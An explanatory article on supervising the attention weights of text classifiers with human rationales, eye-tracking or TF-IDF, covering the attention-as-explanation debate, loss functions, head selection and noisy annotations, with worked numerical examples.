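# Attention supervision in text classifiers and its effect on interpretability

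## What is attention supervision, and why was it tried?

Attention supervision is a method of training text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Many classifiers contain an attention layer, which gives each word a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to 1. The classifier predicts a label from a summary of the text, and the weights determine how much each word's representation counts in that summary. Researchers have often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text and treated the darkest words as the reason for the prediction. Attention supervision adds a term to the training objective that pulls the weights toward a target from outside the model, for instance the words that a person underlined. The practice goes back at least to 2016, and developers of hate-speech classifiers still use it. *X-MuTeST* (2026), which covers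 Hindi, Telugu and English, begins by training attention on human highlights.

### From words to a prediction

To classify the review "I hate this movie", a classifier first splits it into tokens (here the four words, though many systems use pieces of words) and looks up an embedding for each one, which is a list of numbers learned in training. An encoder then turns the embeddings into hidden states, one per token, which also carry information about the surrounding words. In much of the research on attention, the encoder is a recurrent network, usually a bidirectional LSTM. It processes the sentence once in each direction and keeps a running memory, so the hidden state for "movie" contains some information about "hate".

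The attention layer sits on top of the encoder. It compares each hidden state $h_t$ with a learned vector to get a score $s_t$. A softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total, turns the scores into attention weights $a_t$. The layer then adds up the hidden states in proportion to their weights, and a final layer with parameters $\theta$ converts the sum $c$ into a probability:

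$$a_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad c = \sum_t a_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c)$$

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, clarified the role of attention by rewriting the last step as a weighted average of token polarities. Because the final layer is linear, $\theta \cdot c$ equals $\sum_t a_t p_t$, where $p_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ is the polarity of a single token, which measures how positive or negative it is. The attention weight $a_t$ sets how much a token counts and the polarity sets the direction of its effect, but a heatmap shows only the weights.

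A heatmap can also mislead because each weight applies to a hidden state, not to the word printed at that position. On three classification tasks, *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov et al., 2021) found only a weak relationship between input words and the hidden states at the same positions.

Transformers, the family that includes BERT, have no single attention layer of this kind. Each of their layers contains several heads, and in each head every token has its own set of weights over all the tokens, so a text of n tokens has an n-by-n table of weights per head. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation in two phases. The head first derives a query, a key and a value vector from each token, and the match between one token's query and another's key gives the weight.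 It then averages the value vectors with those weights to build a new representation of each token for the next layer. A BERT classifier usually predicts from the final representation of a special token at the start of the text. Supervising a transformer's attention therefore requires choosing which weights to supervise. Within a chosen head, *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares supervising the special token's row of the table with supervising the average over all rows.

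### The added loss

In ordinary training, the classifier adjusts its parameters to reduce a task loss, which measures how far the predicted label is from the true one. Nothing in that loss refers to the attention weights directly. They settle wherever the pursuit of correct labels leaves them. Attention supervision treats the weights as a second output with a right answer of its own. In the form that Choi, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Less is More*, give it, the joint loss is

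$$L = L_{task} + \mu \cdot L_{att}, \qquad L_{att} = -\sum_t q_t \log a_t$$

where $q_t$ is the attention target for token t and μ is the supervision weight. The attention term is a cross-entropy, though some researchers use squared error instead. Choi and colleagues set μ to 1 for two sentiment datasets and to 2 for a smaller newsgroup dataset.

The cross-entropy has a convenient gradient. Since $\log a_t = s_t - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$ and the targets sum to 1, the attention loss equals $\log \sum_j e^{s_j} - \sum_j q_j s_j$. Differentiating with respect to one score, and multiplying by μ, gives

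$$\mu \cdot \frac{\partial L_{att}}{\partial s_t} = \mu \,(a_t - q_t)$$

that is, μ times the current weight minus the target weight. Training moves each score against its gradient, so tokens with too little weight rise and tokens with too much fall, each in proportion to its error.

Suppose the classifier gives the four words of the review weights of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and a person has marked "hate" as the reason for the negative label. With a sharpness of 1, the softmax method of Choi and colleagues sets a target weight of 0.475 for "hate" and 0.175 for each other word.

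| Token | Current weight | Target | Gradient on the score (μ = 1) | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 0.175 | −0.075 | slightly up |
| hate | 0.20 | 0.475 | −0.275 | up most |
| this | 0.30 | 0.175 | +0.125 | down |
| movie | 0.40 | 0.175 | +0.225 | down most |

The attention loss here is about 1.54. Its minimum is about 1.27, reached when the weights match the target exactly. It cannot reach zero because the target is spread over four words. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores would raise the weight of "hate" from 0.20 to about 0.28 and lower that of "movie" from 0.40 to about 0.33. In a real network, the gradient also reaches the encoder and embeddings that produced the scores, so the attention loss can change the hidden states as well as the weights on them.

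### Plausibility and faithfulness

Whether the new weights explain the prediction better depends on what an explanation is for. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the reasons people would give, and faithfulness is how well it describes what the model used to reach its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should define and evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a single counterexample can "disprove" almost any method.

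Plausibility and faithfulness can easily diverge. For example, unhappy reviewers in a training set might tend to write "movie" and happy ones "film". This correlation is spurious because the word choice predicts the label in that dataset but has no bearing on whether anyone liked what they saw. A classifier might rely on it and label "I hate this movie" negative because of the word "movie". A heatmap centred on "hate" would then be plausible but unfaithful, while one centred on "movie" would be faithful but look absurd. In the worked example above, the unsupervised weights did favour "movie". If those weights reflected a real dependence on the word, and supervision changed them without changing the dependence, the heatmap would have become more plausible but less faithful.

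Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because people can compare a heatmap with their own highlights, whereas nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Much of the argument over attention has therefore been about proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on such proxies and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

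### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both conditions on bidirectional LSTMs with an attention layer, using seven classification datasets and several question-answering and inference tasks.

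Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient (how much the output responds to a small change in the word, with attention held fixed) and by leave-one-out (how much the output changes when the word is removed). They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 0 for no correspondence and 1 for identical order. The average τ between attention and gradients was between 0.35 and 0.47 on six of the seven classification datasets, and about 0.1 on the other, a newsgroup dataset. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the figures rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because the LSTM mixes information from different words.

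To test the other condition, they altered the attention weights in trained models. Randomly shuffling the weights often left the prediction almost unchanged, even where one word had held most of the weight. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time", but weights concentrated on "was" gave the same prediction. A heatmap highlighting "waste" would satisfy a reader but reveal little about which words the prediction depended on. In some cases, moving the attention did change the output, as with hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis.

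Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, leaving aside how the encoder had transformed the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In hierarchical models, whose last attention layer weighs whole sentences, removing the most-attended sentence usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. For every model with an encoder, ranking by gradients required fewer removals than ranking by attention in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. Attention did about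 as well as gradients, or better, only in models with no encoder, which supports the suspicion that recurrent networks spread one word's signal over many positions. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and a poor justification for a decision.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had varied the attention weights separately from the parameters that compute them. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so a search run on each review separately can adjust 179 weights while holding only one output steady, and we would expect it to succeed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that the existence of another one does not make it false.

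Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. One compared models trained from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies by chance. Another gave the LSTM's attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and 0.863 with equal weights, so the learned weights do pick out informative words. This is good evidence that attention is not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that it is faithful, since a word can be informative about the label without being what the LSTM relied on.

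Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The two models' predictions and F1 scores stayed close. On film reviews, the adversary scored 0.906 and the original 0.902, though their attention differed by more than half the possible maximum on the divergence measure used. The simple network usually did poorly when guided by the adversary's weights, scoring as low as 0.700 on the same reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that their adversaries should give pause to anyone who relies on attention for the one faithful explanation. A retrospective, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), treats that distinction as resolving the dispute conceptually.

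The adversary is relevant because attention supervision is nearly the same procedure in reverse. The adversary's loss combines a term for the predictions with a term for the attention weights. The second term pushes the weights away from a reference, whereas supervision would pull them toward one. If one training loss can move attention to odd words while barely reducing accuracy, another can presumably move it to sensible ones.

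### Why the weights are so easy to move

Wiegreffe and Pinter had begun with a simpler check, training the classifier with every attention weight fixed at the same value so that it took a plain average of the hidden states. On business and world news, F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped the news datasets from their later tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The loss was larger for film reviews (0.902 to 0.879) and diabetes records (0.775 to 0.706).

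Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, extended the check to tasks with two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and to translation. They also separated models that had equal weights throughout from models that learned attention normally and met equal weights only at test time. Some of their results, in percentage points of accuracy (BLEU points, a measure of overlap with reference translations, in the last row):

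| Task and dataset | Learned attention | Change: uniform in training and testing | Change: uniform in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment, SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Film sentiment, IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| News topic, AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Review rating, Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 |
| Sentence inference, SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| Question answering, CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
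| Translation, Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

Across the four single-text datasets and two architectures, using uniform attention in both training and testing lowered scores by about half a point on average. Imposing it only at test time lowered them by 3.9 points. The rest of the network evidently adapts during training to whatever attention weights it has, and attention supervision is also applied during training.

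Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast between tasks to what the attention weights depend on. With a single text, each score is computed from a hidden state and a fixed vector, so attention acts as a gate that scales each token's contribution. With two texts, the weights over one depend on the other. The collapse on SNLI probably exaggerates the importance of attention itself, because in these models the second sentence affects the prediction only through the attention weights. Uniform weights remove that effect, which would explain why accuracy falls to about 34 per cent, the level expected from guessing among three labels.

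Sun and Lu's polarities show why changing the attention weights can have little effect on a single-text classifier's output. If "hate" has a polarity of −4 and the other three words have 0, the weights affect the prediction. The current weights in the worked example give a total of −0.8, or a 31 per cent probability of "positive", and the target weights give −1.9, or 13 per cent. But if a recurrent encoder has spread the negative sentiment evenly, so that all four hidden states have a polarity of −2, the total is −2 and the probability is 12 per cent whatever the weights.

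The gradient of the task loss with respect to a token's score is proportional to $a_t (p_t - \bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the weighted average of the polarities. When all the polarities are equal, this gradient is zero. The attention loss, whose gradient is $\mu(a_t - q_t)$, can then change the attention weights without opposition from the task loss.

Vashishth and colleagues showed annotators the three most-attended words in film reviews, some with the original weights and some with shuffled ones. The annotators found the words relevant in 84 per cent of the original cases and 12 per cent of the shuffled ones, yet the classifier was still right on 84 per cent of the shuffled reviews. On a question-answering task, however, shuffling cut correct predictions from 98 to 24 per cent. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) is consistent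 with this difference between tasks, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training did not produce different attention on either question answering or inference.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to transformers. Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling BERT's attention weights does hurt accuracy, even on single texts. But they shuffled the weights only after training, and the recurrent models also lost accuracy when their weights were changed only at test time. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed algebraically that when a text is longer than a single head's value vector (64 numbers in the standard design), different attention weights can produce the same output, although the size of the key vector limits which alternatives the head can generate. Supervision can probably change a transformer's attention weights somewhat without hurting accuracy, but less than it can in a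 recurrent model.

### Two hopes, and why they are separate

Supervision appealed to researchers partly because of this dispute. If attention is an unreliable explanation without supervision, perhaps supervising it could make it a better one. Jain and Wallace themselves suggested tying attention to human rationales (the words people highlight as the reason for a label) as a potentially promising approach. They also acknowledged that one of them had earlier presented supervised attention as a source of interpretability. They did not test the approach, but Choi and colleagues cite their paper as having shown that human supervision improves both predictions and explanations.

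Supervision might improve attention-based explanations in two ways. It can very likely make the attention weights more plausible, since they can change so freely without changing the prediction. It might also make them more faithful, which requires the classifier to come to depend on the words its attention favours. Eilertsen and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, claim both improvements for their method. But the weights' freedom to change is also a reason to doubt that supervision makes them more faithful, because they can come to look more plausible without describing the prediction any better.

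Researchers also hoped that attention supervision would improve accuracy, for a different reason. Choi and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review that calls the place "small and crowded" but the service "quick". A classifier may focus on "quick", a strong signal in restaurant reviews generally, and miss that the reviewer was unhappy. Supervision that directs attention to "crowded" could correct the predicted label. A highlighted word also carries information that the label alone does not, which should matter most when labelled texts are scarce. However, uniform attention, which has no learned weights, lowers the score by only half a point, so better weights may add little on the same datasets unless the attention loss also improves the encoder. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes the results of earlier studies as heterogeneous.

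Higher accuracy does not guarantee more interpretable attention, or vice versa. The attention loss might raise accuracy by improving the hidden states while the attention weights remain a poor explanation of the prediction. It might also make every heatmap match the human highlights without changing which mistakes the classifier makes.

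## How do words marked by people become a training target?

Researchers trained text classifiers with highlighted reasons before they began using attention. In 2007, Omar Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to mark the phrases in film reviews that justified each review's label. They then trained a linear classifier to be more confident about each full review than about a copy with those phrases removed. In *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016), Zhang, Marshall and Wallace applied the idea to neural networks. Their network first learns whether a sentence is a reason for a positive label, a reason for a negative label, or neither. It then represents the document as a sum of sentence vectors, each weighted by the estimated probability that the sentence is a reason. On film reviews it reached 90.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.7 per cent for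 a similar network that learned sentence attention from document labels alone.

Zhang and colleagues called this supervised attention, but their weights did not sum to 1, and they finished training the network on the rationales before training it to classify documents. They mentioned adding an attention loss to the classification loss only as an idea for later work.

Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, trained with such a loss but doubted that raw highlights make good targets, because highlights are binary, annotators disagree about what to highlight, and nobody chooses highlights with a particular network in mind. To measure the problem, they trained a classifier on many labelled hotel reviews and kept its attention weights as an "oracle". They then trained new classifiers on only 200 reviews for each of three topics (location, cleanliness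 and service). Average accuracy was 84.9 per cent with no attention target, 85.2 with the raw highlights and 90.0 with the oracle's weights. On beer reviews the raw highlights helped more, adding about three points.

Their remedy was a second network that converts highlights into attention weights. It learns the conversion on tasks with plenty of labels, then applies it to the new task. When an annotator had marked a whole clause about clean rooms, for instance, the converted target concentrated on "clean", "cleanest", "rooms" and "bathroom". This raised the hotel average to 88.4 per cent. A classifier trained without rationales needed between 800 and 3,100 labelled reviews to match that, depending on the topic, whereas highlighting only about doubles the cost of labelling a review. But the method needs a related task with abundant data, and later researchers have mostly converted the marks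 with a simple formula.

Eye-tracking can provide a training target without anyone highlighting words. In *Sequence classification with human attention*, Barrett, Bingel and colleagues (2018) used recordings of adults reading newspaper articles and single sentences. The target was the average time readers looked at each word. The recorded texts were separate from the texts to be classified, so training alternated at random between the two. The mean F1 score over seven test sets, covering sentiment, grammatical errors and abusive language, rose from 60.9 to 62.7. A target based only on how rare each word is in English reached 61.9, so word frequency alone can account for more than half of the gain.

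*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) used what has become the standard form, a joint loss in which the target for attention is a distribution over the marked words. Its classifier decides what one party in a sentence thinks of, or does to, another. In "He endorsed a proposal", the marked word, or rationale, is "endorsed". Supervising attention raised accuracy from 62.4 to 68.7 per cent on a corpus of attitudes in the news (MPQA) and from 80.4 to 88.7 per cent on a corpus of helpful and harmful actions (GFBF). About 100 rationales were enough for a gain of some 2.5 points on the harder version of the task, in which the classifier must also detect whether any relation exists. Training sentences without rationales still helped, as a model trained on just 200 examples, all with rationales, did worse than one trained on every example with far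 fewer rationales.

### The datasets

Four datasets appear repeatedly in research on attention supervision. The average lengths come from *BERT, are you paying attention?* (2026), in which Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues counted tokens after preparing the texts for BERT.

| Dataset | Texts and task | Source of the marks | Average tokens | Average marked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb with rationales | 1,800 film reviews, positive or negative | Phrases highlighted by Zaidan's annotators | 489 | 33 |
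| SST | Short snippets of film reviews, positive or negative | A rule applied to sentiment labels on phrases | 22 | 10 |
| HateXplain | Social media posts: hateful, abusive or normal | Words highlighted by up to three annotators per post | 27 | 11 |
| e-SNLI | About 550,000 sentence pairs: does one follow from, contradict or leave open the other? | Crowd workers' highlights and written explanations | – | – |

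This IMDb set is separate from the larger IMDB collection that Jain and Wallace used. SST has a sentiment label for every phrase in a sentence but no words that people highlighted as reasons, so a heuristic algorithm infers from the labels which words matter.

Written explanations also need converting into marks. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, marked each word in the sentence pair that also occurs in the explanation, except function words such as "a" and "the". In one pair, a dog is swimming in one sentence and asleep in bed in the other. An annotator wrote that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, so the marks fall on "dog", "swims" and "sleeping".

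### From marks to a distribution

Let $m_t$ be 1 if token t has a mark and 0 if not, and suppose k of the n tokens have marks. Attention weights sum to 1 but marks sum to k, so the marks need rescaling before they can serve as a target. One option is to normalise them, dividing each mark by k. Every marked token then has a target of 1/k and every other token has zero. Zhong and colleagues and Stacey and colleagues both did this. The other option is a softmax with sharpness λ:

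$$q_t = \frac{e^{\lambda m_t}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda m_j}}$$

Each marked token now gets $e^{\lambda}$ times the target weight of an unmarked one, whatever the length of the text. With λ = 1, the setting of a plain softmax, the ratio is about 2.7. That is a large difference in a four-word review but a small one in a long text, where the unmarked tokens are so numerous that together they still hold most of the target. If S is the share of the target on marked tokens, then

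$$S = \frac{k e^{\lambda}}{k e^{\lambda} + (n-k)}, \qquad \frac{S}{1-S} = e^{\lambda}\,\frac{k}{n-k}$$

For a text of 300 words with 10 marked, a plain softmax gives $27.2/(27.2+290)$, or about 9 per cent. The share on marked tokens for this and some other texts:

| Text | Uniform weights | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate this movie", 1 of 4 marked | 25% | 48% | 87% | 98% | 100% |
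| 10 of 300 marked | 3% | 9% | 41% | 84% | 100% |
| Average IMDb review | 7% | 16% | 59% | 91% | 100% |
| Average HateXplain post | 41% | 65% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| Average SST snippet | 45% | 69% | 94% | 99% | 100% |

A plain softmax is therefore a weak signal on long texts, where it mostly pushes attention towards uniform. In the 300-word case, a classifier that ignores the marks and spreads its attention evenly is very close to the target. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of the gap between distributions, is 0.03. At λ = 5 it is 2.4, and the initial push on each marked word is about 15 times as strong. If a classifier has learned to put half its attention on the ten marked words, the loss added with a plain softmax pulls that share down towards 9 per cent.

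A larger λ fixes this, but no single value suits every text. Giving the marked words half of the target takes a λ of about 3.4 in the 300-word case and only 0.2 in the average SST snippet. Normalising avoids the choice of λ, but it sets a target of zero for every unmarked word, including any that annotators overlooked. A softmax over the attention scores never produces an exact zero, so the loss keeps pushing the scores apart. Normalising also fails when a text has no marks, because it divides by zero. Zhong and colleagues used a uniform target for sentences with no relation to explain, which a softmax gives automatically when all the marks are equal.

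### Measuring the distance to the target

Researchers have used several losses to compare the attention weights $a_t$ with the target or with the marks themselves. The last column gives each loss for the earlier example, "I hate this movie", using its current weights and plain softmax target. R is the set of marked tokens.

| Loss | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\sum_t q_t \log a_t$ | 1.54 |
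| KL divergence | $\sum_t q_t \log (q_t / a_t)$ | 0.27 |
| Squared error | $\sum_t (a_t - q_t)^2$ | 0.15 |
| Absolute error | $\sum_t \lvert a_t - q_t \rvert$ | 0.70 |
| Order loss | $\sum_{t \in R} \min\left(\frac{a_t}{\max_{j \notin R} a_j} - 1,\ 0\right)^2$ | 0.25 |
| Attention mass | $\sum_{t \notin R} a_t$ | 0.80 |

Training with cross-entropy or with KL divergence in this direction gives the same gradients, because the two differ only by the entropy of the target (1.27 here), which does not depend on the model. The reverse divergence, with $a_t$ and $q_t$ exchanged, would be infinite for a normalised target because it divides by the target's zeros.

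Squared error behaves quite differently on long texts. Differentiating it through the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_t}\sum_j (a_j - q_j)^2 = 2a_t\Big[(a_t - q_t) - \sum_j a_j (a_j - q_j)\Big]$$

The factor $a_t$ at the front means that a marked word with almost no attention receives almost no gradient. In the earlier example of a 300-word text, with a normalised target and uniform attention, cross-entropy gives each marked word a gradient of about −0.097, while squared error gives −0.00064, which is 150 times smaller. Many implementations average the squared error over tokens instead of summing it, which divides the gradient by another 300. But squared error can never exceed 2, while cross-entropy grows without limit as the attention on a marked word approaches zero, so a wrong mark may do less harm under squared error.

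Absolute error is easy to interpret because it is twice the attention that would have to move for the weights to match the target. In the four-word review, 0.35 of the attention would have to move from "this" and "movie" to the other two words.

Order loss and attention mass use the marks directly and constrain the model less than a normalised target, which requires an equal share of attention for each marked word. Attention mass is the total weight on unmarked tokens, which Herrewijnen and colleagues also divide by the length of the text. It falls to zero even if a single marked word receives all the attention. Order loss requires only that every marked token receive more attention than every unmarked one. In the 300-word text, it can reach zero when the marked words together hold barely more than 3 per cent of the attention, so a classifier can satisfy it while producing a nearly flat heatmap.

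Experiments have not identified a single best loss. Stacey and colleagues found that squared error worked better than KL divergence on e-SNLI. Herrewijnen and colleagues compared five losses with two models and four datasets and found that none was best in every case. Order loss sometimes prevented DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, from learning the task at all.

### Which heads and layers to supervise

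An LSTM classifier has one set of attention weights to supervise, but the standard version of BERT has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Within a head, most researchers supervise the row of weights for the special token from which the classifier predicts. In the final layer, only this row can affect the prediction, because the classifier doesn't use the representations that the other rows produce. As with an LSTM, attention to the position of "hate" is not necessarily attention to the word itself, because the vector at that position also contains information from other words.

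Researchers differ more on which heads and layers to supervise. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, some supervise every head in every layer, some supervise a fraction of the heads in each layer, and others supervise only the final layer. Herrewijnen and colleagues averaged the special token's weights over all heads of the final layer. Supervising an average constrains the model less than supervising each head, because one head can concentrate on the marked words while others attend elsewhere, as long as the average matches the target.

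Stacey and colleagues chose which heads to supervise by experiment. They supervised each head of the final layer alone, ranked the heads by how much this helped, and then tried supervising the best 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 together. Supervising three heads worked best for BERT, leaving the others unconstrained, and the final layer worked better than earlier ones. Over 25 training runs, mean accuracy on the SNLI test set rose from 89.8 to 90.2 per cent. The gain was larger on a harder subset of the same data (79.4 to 80.2) and on MNLI, which has sentence pairs from other kinds of text (about 0.9 points). Accuracy did not improve on ANLI, a set that people wrote to fool models. With DeBERTa, the gain on SNLI was only 0.1 points.

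They also supervised a new attention layer added on top of BERT, raising SNLI accuracy to 90.1 per cent. A version of an earlier method, which supervises the average over all heads with a KL loss, reached 90.0 per cent on SNLI and matched the three-head method on MNLI. Choosing heads carefully therefore seems to add at most 0.2 points, and some of that may come from the different loss. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise saw no significant change when they switched to three heads, or to "attention rollout", which combines the weights of all layers.

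### Setting the supervision weight

The losses differ so much in size that the same supervision weight μ can make one dominate training and leave another with almost no effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues measured several of them in a BERT model before any training on the task. On IMDb, attention mass started at 0.99, KL divergence at 0.084 and mean squared error at 0.0000008. The classification loss of a two-class model that gives both classes equal probability is about 0.69, so with μ = 1, squared error would have almost no influence on training. Squared error also varies greatly between datasets. It started 25 times higher on SST, where texts are much shorter.

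This complicates comparisons between losses. In a 2022 comparison, Brihi Joshi and colleagues kept μ at 1 for every loss and found significant gains on out-of-domain data only with absolute error, which may partly reflect the size of each loss. Stacey and colleagues tried values of μ from 0.2 to 1.8 and settled on 1.0 for BERT and 0.8 for DeBERTa. They used these settings with a summed squared error on short sentence pairs, so the values would not transfer to long reviews or to a different loss.

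The weight on the attention loss still needs tuning after rescaling. Herrewijnen and colleagues scaled each attention loss to equal the classification loss at the start of training, then searched for the best weight to apply to the scaled loss. For squared error with BERT on IMDb, the best weight found was 61 with 100 training reviews, 8.6 with 200, 0.34 with 500 and 0.10 with the full set of 1,472. This may mean that rationales help more when there are few labelled examples. But each search had only 20 trials to set both the weight and the learning rate, so these values are probably noisy.

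### When the marks are incomplete or wrong

All these losses treat the marks as correct. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models*, examined what happens when marks are wrong. Their marks came from automatic rules, such as a list of strongly positive and negative words, which makes the errors easy to see. In a sentence about a film that is painful to watch but rewards patient viewers, the words "painful" and "riveting" are marked because the list contains them. An expert gave "riveting" a score of 0.9, "painful" 0.1, and "but", which is not on the list, 0.7. A normalised target built from the list would give "painful" and "riveting" 0.5 each and "but" 0.

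Huang and colleagues designed order loss to account for words that annotators missed. It only requires marked words to rank above unmarked ones, so an unmarked word like "but" can keep a substantial weight. For marked words that do not help, they proposed a gate that switches the loss off at random, with a probability equal to the share of importance already on the marked words. Once one or two useful words hold a large share, the loss is off most of the time and no longer raises the unhelpful marked words to the same level.

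They tested both on SST and on detecting words that signal an event, such as an attack or a meeting, in the ACE-2005 corpus:

| Training loss | F1 on SST | F1 on ACE-2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.851 | 0.698 |
| Squared error, equal targets | 0.854 | 0.705 |
| With gate | 0.854 | 0.714 |
| Order loss | 0.862 | 0.715 |
| Order loss with gate | 0.862 | 0.726 |

The gate made no difference on SST, where the word list marks fewer than one word per sentence on average and marks seldom compete. On ACE-2005, Huang and colleagues also deliberately removed marks and added false ones. Removing 30 per cent of the marks almost eliminated the benefit of the equal-target loss but only slightly reduced that of the order loss. With false marks added, the model trained with the equal-target loss performed worse than the unsupervised model before the additions reached 10 per cent, while performance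 with the gated loss dropped by no more than 0.6 points even at 15 per cent. These losses acted on gradient-based importance scores, not attention weights. Huang and colleagues expected the losses to transfer to attention but did not test this.

People sometimes mark words that matter little to the label. In the MPQA corpus, annotators marked "dissatisfaction over" as the reason for a negative relation, though "over" contributes little. Zhong and colleagues ranked words by attention and counted how many they had to check to reach the word whose removal most reduces the model's confidence. On GFBF, where rationales average fewer than two words, supervision cut this count from about eight to two. On MPQA, where rationales average more than four words, the count was still 17 with supervision, even though people judged the supervised heatmaps more sensible. Zhong and colleagues suspected that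 the redundant words were the cause and recommended marking only the minimum that determines the label. They did not test this explanation by shortening the MPQA rationales, and the two corpora also differ in other ways.

Annotators also differ in how careful they are. *MARTA* (Arous, Dolamic and colleagues, 2021) estimates each crowd worker's reliability while training the classifier. The method works on whole sentences and treats a worker's reliability, r, as the probability that the worker's judgement is right. It uses the same r for labels and rationales, so a worker who often mislabels documents also has less influence on the attention target. If r were known exactly, a mark would multiply the odds that a sentence is a true reason by r/(1 − r). Suppose the attention layer gives a sentence a 0.2 probability of being a true reason. A mark from a worker with a reliability of 0.9 raises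 it to 0.69, one from a worker at 0.6 raises it only to 0.27, and one from a worker at 0.5, whose judgement is no better than a guess, leaves it unchanged. The classifier trains on the revised probabilities as its new attention target, and the method then re-estimates each worker's reliability. These two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

Arous and colleagues tested this on 1,413 Wikipedia articles judged by 58 workers and 400 Amazon reviews judged by 449. Their method reached an F1 score of 0.680 on the articles and 0.960 on the reviews, compared with 0.618 and 0.946 for the strongest standard language model they tested. The gains over their own attention model alone were much larger, but that model lacked both the rationales and the reliability estimates, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of weighting workers from the effect of having rationales. On the articles, the supervised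 attention recovered 71 per cent of the sentences that workers had chosen, but only 22 per cent of the sentences it highlighted were among their choices. Workers usually picked one sentence each, while the model tended to highlight several. Some of the extra sentences were also relevant, so the human marks were incomplete and the low overlap with them is hard to interpret.

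## Can word statistics such as TF-IDF show attention where to look?

Highlighting takes annotators' time, and the marks can still miss relevant passages, as they did in the Wikipedia articles. A word statistic costs almost nothing and gives a score to every word of every training text. The best known is TF-IDF, which combines two quantities that search engines have relied on for decades:

$$\text{TF-IDF}(w,d) = \text{tf}(w,d) \times \ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

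Here tf(w, d) is the number of times word w occurs in document d, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(w) is the number that contain w. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency, or IDF. It is zero for a word that occurs in every document and grows as the word becomes rarer.

### From scores to a target

Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 reviews, "not" occurs in 600, "good" in 300, "dull" in 20 and a particular place name in 2. For a review that uses each word once, dividing each TF-IDF score by the sum of all four gives a normalised target, while a softmax with a sharpness of 1 gives a different one.

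| Word | Reviews containing it | TF-IDF | Normalised target | Softmax target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 600 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| good | 300 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| dull | 20 | 3.91 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| (place name) | 2 | 6.21 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The place name gets over half of the normalised target, and the negation gets almost none. The softmax increases this imbalance because its exponential cancels the logarithm in IDF, making each word's share proportional to N/df. Raw TF-IDF scores need a small sharpness, whereas human marks, which are only 0 or 1, need a large one on long texts.

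The place name scores higher because TF-IDF ignores the labels. "Dull" would get the same score if it were equally common in positive and negative reviews. TF-IDF also ignores context, so "good" has the same score in "good food" as in "not good". These faults probably matter less for sorting news by topic, where rare words such as company names often indicate the topic.

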